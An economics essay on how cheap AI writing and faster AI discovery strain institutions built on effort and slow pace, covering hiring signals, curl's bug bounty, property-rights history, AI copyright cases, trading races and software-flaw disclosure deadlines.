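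These falls look much larger than the two-fifths drop Galdin and Silbert found, but part of the difference comes from how the effects were measured. Cui and colleagues measured the benefit of a fixed improvement in tailoring. By that kind of measure, Galdin and Silbert also found a drop of almost two-thirds. Their two-fifths figure accounts for scores having become more spread out.

The new tool was not the only cause, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger general model, a month earlier. The results were similar when the analysis accounted for GPT-4. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall hiring rate, even though employers relied less on the letters.

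### Graduate jobs in the Netherlands

Cover letters for permanent jobs are longer and deal more with motivation. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities in spring 2024 and gave them an hour to write a letter to one of four employers: Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. They let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT and blocked it for the others. Recruiters from the firms then graded the letters without knowing about the two groups.

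Access to ChatGPT raised the grades by more than 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest gains among weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. Recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. ChatGPT improved introductions and conclusions but not the passages on motivation, even though students repeatedly asked for help with those. Letters written with access to ChatGPT had 39 per cent fewer grammatical errors but longer words, and recruiters found them no clearer overall.

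In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters and did no better than chance at telling which students had used ChatGPT. Recruiters who knew which letters had AI help gave higher marks to the best unaided letters and were more likely to invite their writers. Reliable labels would therefore restore some of the advantage of good writers.

The students used ChatGPT 3.5, the best free version at the time. In SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the researchers, calls the results conservative for that reason. The finding most likely to be out of date is that the passages on motivation were weak. If newer models can write convincingly about why someone wants a job, the letters will bring more interviews at first, and then recruiters will learn less from them.

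### When AI makes signals more informative

AI writing help can hide differences in ability or make them clearer, depending on whom it helps more. Suppose a weak applicant's pitch would score 4 without help and a strong applicant's 6. If AI adds 3 points to the weak pitch and 1 to the strong one, both score 7 and the employer can no longer tell them apart. If it adds 1 point to the weak pitch and 3 to the strong one, the scores are 5 and 9, and the difference is easier to see.

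*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) turned this idea into a general condition. The result depends on the covariance between expertise and the boost from AI, which is positive when experts tend to gain more than non-experts. A slightly positive covariance is not enough, because AI also helps people of equal expertise by different amounts. This adds noise, which experts' extra gain has to outweigh.

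They tested the theory in 2023 with 343 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each person wrote pitches for a job or a new business in a field they knew and in one they did not, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Evaluators with hiring or investing experience, who knew which pitches had AI help, guessed which writers were experts.

With ChatGPT, the pitches looked better and more alike, and the evaluators' errors rose by 4 to 9 per cent on two of the measures. The average squared error, a simpler measure, did not clearly change. Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, however, experts gained more than novices, and one measure of error fell. A second measure also fell, but that drop could be due to chance. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that these experts knew the English terms of their trade and could direct ChatGPT better.

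The experiment is better evidence that both outcomes are possible than of how often each occurs. The "experts" had some experience in a field and worked for about $12 an hour. When Benzell and Fradkin interviewed Bo Cowgill for *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode named after the paper, Fradkin doubted that any real expert in data science would have taken part. Cowgill replied that the theory only requires some people to know more than others.

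Cowgill also suggested in the interview that AI hides ability most when a task has a low ceiling. If many people can already write a nearly perfect cover letter, AI can only help the others catch up. An open-ended task, such as analysing a difficult set of data with any tools the applicant likes, leaves the best applicants room to do better than the rest. Employers may therefore do better to change the task than to ban AI. But as models improve, a task that leaves this room today may soon stop doing so.

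A related objection is that poor writing can conceal ability. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Emma Wiles and others, in which a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar helped job-seekers find work without making employers less satisfied. Correcting such mistakes can help an employer understand a good applicant. The danger is greater when the tool writes the text that the employer takes as evidence of effort.

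### What employers can use instead

Employers can judge applicants by their past work instead of a letter. On Freelancer.com, the link between a worker's review score and callbacks strengthened by 5 per cent after the writing tool arrived, although the link with job offers did not change. Reviews are harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers have none. They could once make up for this with a careful proposal, but that has become less reliable.

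In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin recommends live conversations, tests and short trial contracts. An employer might pay someone to do the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. This gives much better evidence than a letter, but an employer who tries five people on the same tenth pays for half the job and gets only a tenth of it done. Such trials make sense for valuable work, but hardly for a $100 website repair.

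AI can make interviews cheaper. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* summarises a study by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each of 70,000 job applicants. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, 18 per cent more people starting work and 17 per cent more staying at least 30 days. These gains are among all applicants, so much of the rise in retention reflects the extra offers, but there is no sign that the additional hires were poor ones.

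An AI interview also restores some of the effort that AI writing removed, because the applicant has to spend time on it, while the employer spends very little. But the study compared AI interviewers with human ones, not interviews with letters. AI interviews will also stop filtering applicants if applicants can have another AI answer for them.

Software that only reads applications is less promising, because reading letters faster does not help if they no longer reflect ability. More than half of the organisations in a survey by the Society for Human Resource Management used AI in recruiting in 2025, according to Hospitality Net's *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable*.

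### Institutions that relied on effort to limit volume

Some institutions need effort mainly to keep the number of submissions manageable. Let R be the reward for a successful submission, q the chance of success, w the cost of writing it and F any fee. Sending it pays if

q × R > w + F.

A sender ignores the time others spend reading a submission. Suppose a software project pays $1,000 for each security flaw reported to it, and a made-up report has a 2 per cent chance of fooling the project. The expected reward is $20. If a convincing fake takes an evening's work worth $100, sending one loses money on average. If AI can write one for $1, the sender expects to gain $19 per report and can send many. Each report might take the project's experts two hours to check.

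This is roughly what happened to curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. Its bug bounty, a scheme that paid for reports of security flaws, began in April 2019. According to the website CoClaw, it paid over $100,000 and helped uncover 87 confirmed flaws, which works out at more than $1,100 per flaw. The scheme ended in January 2026 because of worthless AI-generated reports. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, curl received seven submissions within sixteen hours, and 20 since the start of the year. Twenty submissions would be few for a large company's recruiters, but a small team has to investigate every security report in case the flaw is real.

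According to LWN, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, had tried milder remedies. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat, but not well enough. Like Allen's "hostage capital" among aristocrats, it deters only people who have a reputation to lose, and someone using a new account doesn't have one.

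Ending the bounty reduces R to zero, so a fake report no longer pays even if it takes no effort to write. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the money had given people too strong a reason to invent problems. Curl still welcomes genuine reports, and in February it returned to HackerOne, a platform for submitting them. But skilled people who search for flaws for a living now have less reason to look at curl.

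Charging a fee for each report would have let the project keep the reward. In the invented example, a $25 fee would make fake reports unprofitable, while someone with an even chance of earning $1,000 would still pay it. But a person who found a flaw by accident and wanted no reward would have to pay to report it. A deposit that the project returns for any honest report would be fairer, though someone would have to decide which mistaken reports were honest.

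Job applications have the same problem on a larger scale. Cui and colleagues cite a LinkedIn report that, as of 2025, applications had risen 45 per cent in a year, an increase many observers attribute largely to AI. On Freelancer.com, an application's chance of success fell by more than half after ChatGPT's release. Lower chances give each applicant a reason to send more applications, which lowers everyone's chances again. AI agents that search and apply on their own would further reduce the effort of applying.

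Scientific journals and research funders are vulnerable for a similar reason. Writing a paper or grant proposal used to take far longer than reviewing one, so a limited number of reviewers could keep up. If AI speeds up writing much more than reviewing, the queue will grow even if every submission is honest. Journals could charge for submissions, but fees would be hardest on researchers without funding. A limit on submissions per person would treat rich and poor alike, but it would require identity checks and hold back unusually productive people. Relying on an author's record would limit reviewers' work but put newcomers at a disadvantage, as on Freelancer.com.

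Courts have less freedom to turn people away, since a poor person with a badly written claim may still be in the right. But they can deter lawyers from careless filings, because lawyers can lose their licence. Cowgill and colleagues mention a US federal case in which a judge penalised a lawyer who had used ChatGPT on a brief, after finding invented quotations in it. Such penalties are less of a deterrent to people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose.

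Public consultations, in which a government agency invites comments on a proposed rule, have no prize that could be removed. Charging a fee would deter the people the agency most needs to hear from. Checking identities would stop one person from posing as a thousand, but it would reduce privacy and could deter people who fear retaliation. It also would not show how strongly people feel when each has spent only a few seconds on a comment. An agency can still learn from the facts and arguments in the comments, and AI can help sort them, but the number of long, carefully worded replies is no longer a good guide to public concern.

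## Property rights and the cost of keeping others out

The effort of writing used to discourage unwanted reports and applications, at no cost to the people who received them. Owners of land and ideas usually have to pay for protection, such as fences, guards, surveyors and lawyers. The cost of keeping others from using a resource, called the exclusion cost, depends on the available technology. When it falls, ownership becomes practical where it wasn't worthwhile before, and when it rises, an existing right can become too expensive to keep.

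### Demsetz's cost comparison

The economist Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, argued that exclusive rights appear when the gain from having them exceeds the cost. Where anyone may hunt or farm, each user bears only part of the damage from overuse, so people take too much and invest too little. An owner who can exclude others bears the whole loss and keeps the whole benefit. Let G be the yearly gain from making a resource exclusive, D the cost of defining the right, such as marking boundaries and settling claims, and E the cost of enforcing it. Exclusive ownership pays if

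G > D + E.

Suppose a family can kill 20 beavers this winter, or spare them and take 50 next winter. If ten families hunt the same woods, it can expect to get only five of the 50, so it does better to kill the 20 now. If it had its own territory, it would gain 30 pelts by waiting. But marking and guarding a territory takes 60 days a year, so if a pelt is worth one day's work, the territory is not worth having. If traders arrive and a pelt becomes worth three days' work, the gain rises to 90 days and the territory is worth having.

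Drawing on research by the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, Demsetz thought something like this had happened among the Innu around Quebec, whom he calls the Montagnes. Jesuit accounts from 1633–34 and 1647–48 give no sign of private hunting land. By the early eighteenth century, hunters near Quebec were allotting areas to separate groups, at first temporarily. An account from 1723 describes them marking trees with their crests, and by mid-century the territories were fairly stable. The oldest and most complete private territories lay near the early centres of the fur trade. One early rule let a starving person kill and eat another's beaver if they left the fur and the tail, so the exclusive right protected what traders wanted but didn't stop people in need from taking the meat.

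On the southwestern plains, people did not develop similar rights. Demsetz explains that the animals there had less commercial value and wandered far, so the gain from keeping others out (G) was small and the cost of doing so (E) was large. In the Northwest, where forest animals lived in small areas and trading ships called often, families owned hunting land and could pass it on to their heirs.

The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence for it comes from a few travellers' accounts. The fur trade also brought Europeans with their own ideas about ownership, so the match in time and place does not show that the cost comparison alone produced the territories.

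### Barbed wire on the American plains

Barbed wire is a better test because it directly changed the cost of keeping others out, and because researchers can compare places where it mattered more with places where it mattered less. American law generally required farmers to fence other people's cattle out. A farmer without a lawful fence had no right to compensation for trampled crops. In 1872, the country's fences were worth roughly as much as all its livestock (Hornbeck 2010, *Barbed Wire*).

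Wood for fencing was scarce on the plains. In Iowa, a wooden fence cost $0.91 to $1.31 per rod (16.5 feet) in 1871, while a barbed wire fence cost less than $0.30 by 1885. A square farm of 160 acres, the standard homestead, needed 640 rods of fence, which would have cost about $580 to $840 in wood but less than $200 in wire.

Joseph Glidden, a farmer, patented the most successful barbed wire design in 1874. Timber prices depended on how much woodland a county had, but wire prices did not. Farmers on the prairie often bought five or ten acres of woodland some miles away and cut their own rails, so a county needed roughly 4 per cent woodland to supply every farm. Farmers in counties with less than that had faced the highest fencing costs and gained most from the new wire. Hornbeck therefore treated timber-poor counties as the group exposed to the change, and compared counties with no woodland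 to counties with 6 per cent.

The comparison runs from 1880, when mass distribution of barbed wire was just beginning, to 1900. By then, nearly all new fences were barbed wire, and further price cuts helped every county equally. The sample came from Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, Minnesota, Texas and Colorado.

| Outcome | Period | Change in counties with no woodland, relative to those with 6% |
|---|---|---|
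| Share of farmland improved, for example by ploughing | 1880–1900 | +19 percentage points |
| Share of county land in farms | 1880–1900 | +26 percentage points |
| Share of farmland under crops | 1880–1890 | +12 percentage points |
| Output per acre, all six main crops | 1880–1890 | +23% |
| Output per acre, five crops easily damaged by cattle | 1880–1890 | +29% |
| Output per acre, hay | 1880–1890 | No change |
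| Land value | 1880–1890 | +50% |

The most useful check compares grain with hay, because cattle do much less damage to a hayfield than to standing corn or wheat. Better protection should therefore have helped grain more, and it did. A general improvement in the weather or the soil of timber-poor counties would probably have raised hay yields too. The extra gains in land improvement were also absent before 1880 and after 1900, and in the comparison between counties with 6 and 12 per cent woodland, where farmers already had enough timber.

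The increase in settlement is less certain, because it shrinks in some versions of the analysis. Wire also helped farmers manage their own cattle, as well as keep out other people's. If managing their own cattle had been the main benefit, farmers should have raised more cattle alongside their crops. Instead, counties specialised more in crops or cattle, and cattle production hardly rose.

Hornbeck estimates the total gain in land values at $103 million, about 0.9 per cent of US national income in 1880. That figure does not subtract what ranchers lost as the open range closed. Ranchers and farmers fought over the new fences in "fence-cutting wars" that lasted until the late 1880s.

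Changing the law without fences had achieved little. In 1871 Nebraska made livestock owners liable for damage to unfenced crops, but a farmer on the frontier could seldom prove whose cattle had done the damage and then make the owner pay. Over the next decade, the improved share of farmland in the state's timber-poor counties fell by 22 percentage points relative to counties with 6 per cent woodland, then rose by 29 points in the 1880s, after wire arrived. Farmers had secure legal title all along, but wire made it affordable to use the land for crops.

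### Ownership of the air

A new technology can also make an exclusive right unworkable. An old common-law doctrine gave landowners the air above their land without limit, which caused almost no problems while nobody could fly. Once there were aircraft, a 2,500-mile flight over farms half a mile wide would have crossed 5,000 of them, and any owner could have refused permission or sued for trespass. Owners would have gained very little from excluding aircraft thousands of feet up, but having to bargain with all of them would have stopped aviation.

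The US Congress dealt with this in 1926 by opening the air above a minimum safe altitude to the public. Twenty years later, *United States v. Causby* addressed what rights landowners still had in the air above a chicken farm near an airport in Greensboro, North Carolina. Military aircraft coming in to land passed 83 feet above the ground and 67 feet above the house. The noise and lights kept the family awake, and about 150 chickens died after flying into walls in fright.

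The U.S. Supreme Court held that the old doctrine "has no place in the modern world", but ruled for the farmers. It held that landowners still own at least as much of the air as they can occupy or use, and must be compensated for flights so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land. For airliners, the public zone began at 500 feet by day and 1,000 feet at night, well above the farm. The law therefore removed landowners' right to exclude aircraft at heights where exclusion would have blocked travel for little benefit, and kept it near the ground, where people build, plant trees and sleep.

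### Who changes the rule, and who loses

Demsetz cites air rights as an example of his theory, but the theory does not explain who changes property rights. He wrote that Western societies had adjusted them mostly through gradual shifts in custom and court decisions, partly by trial and error. He expected efficient rules to last in a society that cares greatly about efficiency, but this assumes much of what he needed to prove. Each farmer on the plains could decide to buy barbed wire, whereas opening the air to aircraft took an act of Congress, and legislators don't necessarily choose the rule that brings the largest total gain.

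Shared ownership can also be more stable than Demsetz suggests. He defined communal ownership as a right that every member of a community can exercise, and thought members would find it too hard to agree on limits and police them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), described communities that had done both for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to enforce because the cows in a barn are easy to count. Outsiders had no right to the pasture. Villagers had much of the protection of private ownership without having to divide the mountain.

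English villages had similar rules. According to a Hoover Institution essay, more than a third of parishes in 1750 still had open fields, in which each farmer owned scattered strips, and shared commons. Local courts enforced rules on their use. New methods such as planting turnips and rotating four crops could restore depleted soil, but farmers in an open field had to agree before adopting them. These methods therefore increased the gain from separate, enclosed farms.

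Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, estimated the size of the gain. Parishes that expected to benefit were more likely to apply to Parliament, so comparing enclosed parishes with others would be misleading. But each bill also had to satisfy a committee, usually of local members of Parliament, that checked it against detailed procedural rules. They therefore predicted whether a parish would be enclosed from the success rate of petitions from nearby parishes, which would have faced similar committees. The parish's own prospects should have had little effect on that rate.

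By this method, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 per cent in parishes where the committee's decision could make a difference. Many others had already enclosed some of their land and had less to gain. Heldring and colleagues put the average effect across all parishes 75 to 78 per cent lower, at roughly 10 per cent. Enclosure also joined up scattered strips and brought new roads, so the estimates do not isolate the effect of private ownership. Even so, they are evidence against the view that village rules managed the land as well as private owners could have.

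The gains went disproportionately to large owners. A parish-wide enclosure once needed every landowner's consent. Under the parliamentary procedure, the owners of three-quarters of the land by value could push it through, so one landlord with 75 acres could overrule 25 neighbours with an acre of similar land each. The Gini coefficient of land values, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, averaged 0.74, and it rose by 0.22. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2023) cites evidence that the number of small landowners in Northamptonshire fell by 21 per cent in parishes that enclosed and did not change in the others. Some people lost customary rights to the commons without compensation, and others could not afford their share of the legal and fencing costs. The total gain might have been enough to compensate them all, but the procedure did not require compensation for everyone who lost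 out.

### What copyright assumes

Barbed wire made it cheaper to keep others out, whereas digital technology has made it harder for authors to stop people from copying their work. Reading a book does not use it up, so copyright has no equivalent of overgrazing to prevent. The case for copyright is that too few people would write without it. Demsetz makes this argument briefly, adding that an author with exclusive rights will not automatically take account of how a new idea affects the value of older ones.

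Suppose a travel guide takes $40,000 worth of work to write and $1 to print, and 5,000 people will pay $10 for it. The author earns $45,000 after printing costs, enough to make the work worthwhile. If anyone may sell copies, competition pushes the price towards $1 and the author recovers almost nothing. Copyright prevents this, but it also excludes readers who would have paid between $1 and $10.

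Copyright worked best when copying needed a printing press, because there were few printers to watch. It was also based on the assumption that the main threat to an author's income was someone else selling the author's own words. It protects the way a work expresses something, but not its facts, ideas or general style.

AI makes both assumptions less reliable. Developers usually have to copy whole works to train a model, but they do this inside the company, where authors cannot see it. The model can then write a competing guide without repeating a sentence from the original. If AI-written guides take 1,000 of the author's 5,000 buyers, the author's earnings fall to $36,000, less than the cost of the work, even though nobody has sold an illegal copy.

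Requiring permission for all training would create the same kind of problem as requiring aircraft to get permission from every landowner below. If finding and negotiating with the owner of each book cost $50, clearing the rights to seven million books would cost $350 million before any author received a fee. However, a model may compete with the authors whose books it was trained on. That would make training more like flying over a farm at 83 feet, which harms the farmer, than flying over it at 10,000 feet.

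The US Copyright Office refuses to register works that AI made alone, and the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that position in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). The Office's policy fits the economic case for copyright, since a work that costs almost nothing to produce needs little protection to make it worth producing. But human authors may then have to compete with text that anyone can copy for free.

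### The American court cases

US courts have to decide whether training AI on copyrighted work is "fair use", which is lawful without permission. They consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it is used and the effect on its market. Judges can therefore treat a new technology differently from case to case without waiting for a new law.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California found for AI companies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but storing pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge accepted Meta's defence on the evidence before the court, but said that copying books for training will often be illegal (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). That judge took seriously the harm from AI output that competes with a book without copying it. Both decisions depended on their particular facts,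 so later cases could turn out differently (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, 2026).

Anthropic had stored more than seven million pirated books, and it then settled the claims over them for $1.5 billion. The settlement, which received final approval in July 2026, shows that authors can still make a large company pay for taking copies illegally, but it did not establish a fee for training. Under the reasoning in *Bartz*, a company can buy one copy of each book and train on it, and the author receives the price of a single sale.

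A case about legal research went the other way. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions with short summaries of their legal points, called headnotes. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a competing search tool. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters refused to license its material. ROSS hired a contractor that wrote about 25,000 training memos, using thousands of the headnotes to frame the questions. The tool showed customers passages from judges' opinions, which have no copyright, and none of Westlaw's text.

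On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS's use of Thomson Reuters' headnotes was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to their owner's and hoped to compete directly with that owner. The ruling was the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

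The ruling's effect on chatbots is disputed. The court stressed that ROSS's tool was not generative, meaning it did not write new text. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning threatens generative AI companies too. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, goes further, interpreting the decision to rule out fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. That interpretation is much broader than the court's own summary, which rests on direct competition and similar purpose.

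Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in very few ways. Headnotes often follow the judge's language closely, so if this objection is right, the ruling gives a private company some control over statements of the law.

In October 2026, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic, partly under a US law against bypassing technical protections on digital works. These protections are the closest thing publishers have to a fence, and Nebraska's experience suggests that a legal right may be worth little without one. Eight more AI copyright suits followed in November, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), while opposition grew to an Australian proposal on AI and copyright.

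So far, copyright is adapting to two uses of AI that resemble older disputes: taking pirated copies, and using a competitor's material to build a substitute. Adaptation has been slow and expensive, and few individual authors could afford a case like Thomson Reuters's suit against ROSS. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. The trial judge first left fair use to a jury, then changed his mind and decided it himself in February 2025. By then, ROSS was bankrupt (Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*).

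Copyright is least effective against AI output that takes an author's readers without copying the author's words. Extending it to cover such competition would be risky, because human writers also learn from books and then compete with them. One alternative is a compulsory licence, which would let companies train on any published work if they paid into a fund for authors. This would avoid millions of negotiations, but someone would have to set the fee and divide the money, and authors would lose the right to refuse. Whether a compulsory licence would serve readers and writers better than current copyright law depends on how much AI competition reduces the supply of new human work, which the courts did not measure in any of these rulings.

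## Rules that assume a slower pace

Thomson Reuters waited more than six years for an appeals ruling on its suit against ROSS, while AI companies replaced their models every few months. Many rules set a deadline, a yearly review or the order of a queue, and the people who wrote them had some idea of how fast others would act. If events speed up, the same rule can have a very different effect.

Suppose an inspector checks a manufacturer's product once a year. If the manufacturer changes the design every three years, each design gets about three inspections. If it changes the design every three months, three out of four designs are never inspected. The inspector works as carefully as before, but most buyers get a design that nobody has checked. More frequent inspections would help here. In other cases the better remedy is to slow the activity itself, as some economists have proposed for trading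 on stock exchanges.

### A race on a stock exchange

Trading on most stock exchanges is continuous. Traders send in offers to buy or sell at a stated price, and the exchange keeps a list of unmatched offers. It handles messages one at a time, and among offers at the same price, the earliest trades first. Traders on exchange floors used versions of these rules long before computers. People could not tell which of two offers came first if they were a thousandth of a second apart, as computers can, so nobody spent money on being that much earlier.

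*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argued that this way of running an exchange is now a design flaw. An example with invented prices shows why. A trading firm called a market maker offers to buy shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index at $99.99 and to sell 1,000 at $100.01. It makes its money from the two-cent difference. Then the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, and every firm with a fast data feed can see that the fund is now worth $100.10.

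The market maker sends a message to cancel its old offer. At the same moment, nine other firms send orders to buy at $100.01. The exchange acts on whichever message it processes first. If a buyer's order is first, the buyer gains nine cents a share, or $90, at the market maker's expense. If all ten firms are equally fast, the cancellation is first one time in ten, so the market maker expects to lose $81 on each jump.

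The market maker recovers the money from ordinary investors. If there is one such jump for every hundred ordinary trades of 1,000 shares, it needs an extra 81 cents per trade and quotes slightly worse prices to get it. Each firm also has a reason to buy faster equipment, because a small lead wins more races. If all ten firms do so, each has spent the money and has the same chance of winning as before. Trading firms have paid for microwave links between cities, cables across oceans and space beside the exchanges' computers.

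Budish and his co-authors proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then find a single price at which supply matches demand. Investors would wait a tenth of a second at most. In the example, the market maker would have until the end of the interval to cancel. A rival that is ten microseconds (millionths of a second) faster would benefit only if the news came in the last ten microseconds of the interval, which happens about one time in 10,000. Even if the market maker missed the cut-off, the nine buyers would have to outbid each other in the same auction, which would push the price towards $100.10 and leave little profit in being early.

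### What the races cost investors

For years nobody could say how common these races were, because ordinary market data leave out failed orders. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) solved this by using the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The data covered the 350 largest British companies on the exchange in autumn 2015. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

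| Races in the 100 largest companies' shares | |
|---|---|
| Races per company per day | 537 |
| Winner's most common lead over the first loser | 5–10 microseconds |
| Share of trading volume | 22% |

The average race was worth only about £2. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, mostly by trading against offers from firms outside that group. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived after the loser's because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

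Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other traders about 0.5 basis points, or 50p on a trade of £10,000. Investors paid just over 3 basis points to trade immediately, so a design without races would cut that cost by about 17 per cent. Extending the estimate to stock markets worldwide gives a total of around $5 billion a year.

A lobbyist for high-speed traders had called widespread racing of this kind a myth, but the London data show that it happens. The 17 per cent figure is less certain, because it comes from a model of what market makers would charge if they no longer lost races, not from a trial in London. The estimates also depend on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. With the widest definition, which allowed up to three milliseconds, races made up 44 per cent of volume.

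Electronic trading has on the whole made buying and selling shares cheaper than when people did the work. Continuous trading may therefore serve investors better now than it ever did on a trading floor, but still serve them worse than batch auctions would.

### Why exchanges kept continuous trading

Exchanges charge fees on trades and also sell speed, through faster data feeds and space close to their computers. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim model an industry in which competition keeps trading fees low but selling speed remains very profitable. Batch auctions would make a lead of a few microseconds almost worthless, so an exchange that adopted them would lose much of its income from selling speed.

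Suppose an exchange earns $100 million a year from selling speed, and switching would save its investors $300 million. The switch is worthwhile overall, but the exchange would earn less unless it could recover a third of those savings through higher fees, and competition from other exchanges makes that difficult. A new exchange would have no income from speed to protect, but the established ones could copy its design if it succeeded.

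All 13 US stock exchanges still used continuous trading in early 2019, according to the abstract reproduced in *why is it hard for securities exchanges* (2019). Regulators could have forced a change. Several investigated high-speed trading, and some had to rule on proposals for "speed bumps", short delays meant to reduce the advantage of the fastest firms. As of 2021, they had not broadly agreed on what to do. The cost to any one investor is a few pence per trade, which is too little to motivate a campaign.

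### How long to keep a software flaw secret

People who find a security flaw in software usually report it privately to the software's maker and wait, customarily up to 90 days, before publishing the details. This embargo gives the maker time to write a fix before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry.

An embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the same flaw. Let r be the chance that an attacker finds it independently in any 30 days. Over n such periods, the chance is

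1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of finding a software flaw each month, the chance over 90 days is about 6 per cent, and waiting that long to publish the flaw is fairly safe. If the monthly chance is 30 per cent, the chance over 90 days is 66 per cent. Publishing after 30 days would shorten the period in which attackers know about the flaw and users do not. But it would also inform every other attacker, so it helps only if the maker can have a fix ready by then.

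Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, concluded in November 2026 that it was waiting too long to publish their details. Since 2021 it had given makers 90 days to produce a fix, then waited another 30 days for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI has made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost at once, so holding back the details after a fix is released gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team abolished the extra 30 days immediately. It will reduce the main period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

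The cuts are gradual because software makers warned that a sudden change would expose flaws they could not yet fix. Makers might also neglect more serious flaws that had no deadline, or stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. These objections concern the speed of the change, and Project Zero's timetable resolves them only if makers can fix flaws faster by 2028.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the wait before public disclosure to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change applies to flaws the company reports from January 2027. Anthropic argues that the old norms relied on fixes moving at human speed and on others being unlikely to find the same flaw. It reports that such rediscoveries have become more common but gives no rate, so outsiders cannot work out whether 30 days is better than 45 or 60.

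The two policies differ in other ways. Project Zero ignores severity when setting its deadline, since attackers are as likely to find a serious flaw as a minor one. Anthropic withholds full technical details for 30 days after a fix appears, a delay that Project Zero considers useless. Anthropic also makes exceptions for software that is slow to update, such as critical infrastructure systems.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

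Roughly 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws that could let an outsider take control of a web server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer had noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix. Since nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, work stalled repeatedly for months.

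On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported that an attacker could exploit it. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The maintainers made the fix their top priority and released it on 21 October, 71 days after the reports. The flaws were in parts of PHP that almost every website uses, so a careless fix could have broken a lot of other software.

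Secrecy held until the day before the release, when reference numbers for the two flaws began to circulate online. Such a hint would once have been of little use. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) reports that the head of the software company Chainguard said his team had used a leading AI model to find the same bugs in one night, after a researcher mentioned that a PHP flaw was coming. In September, Schneier (2026) had quoted a programmer with a similar experience in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was.

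The PHP maintainers brought the release forward, and Chainguard shipped the fix to its own customers several hours before the agreed time. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Nine days later, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that the feared wave of attacks had largely been averted.

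The two reports on the same day and Chainguard's night of work are arguments for shorter deadlines, but a strict 30-day limit would have made the flaws public on 10 September, almost six weeks before the fix was ready. A tighter deadline would probably not have sped up the fix by that much, because the foundation's security staff had already put it ahead of everything else. Deciding earlier, in 2024 or 2025, would have saved that time. The security team has since begun changing its procedures so that a majority can decide.

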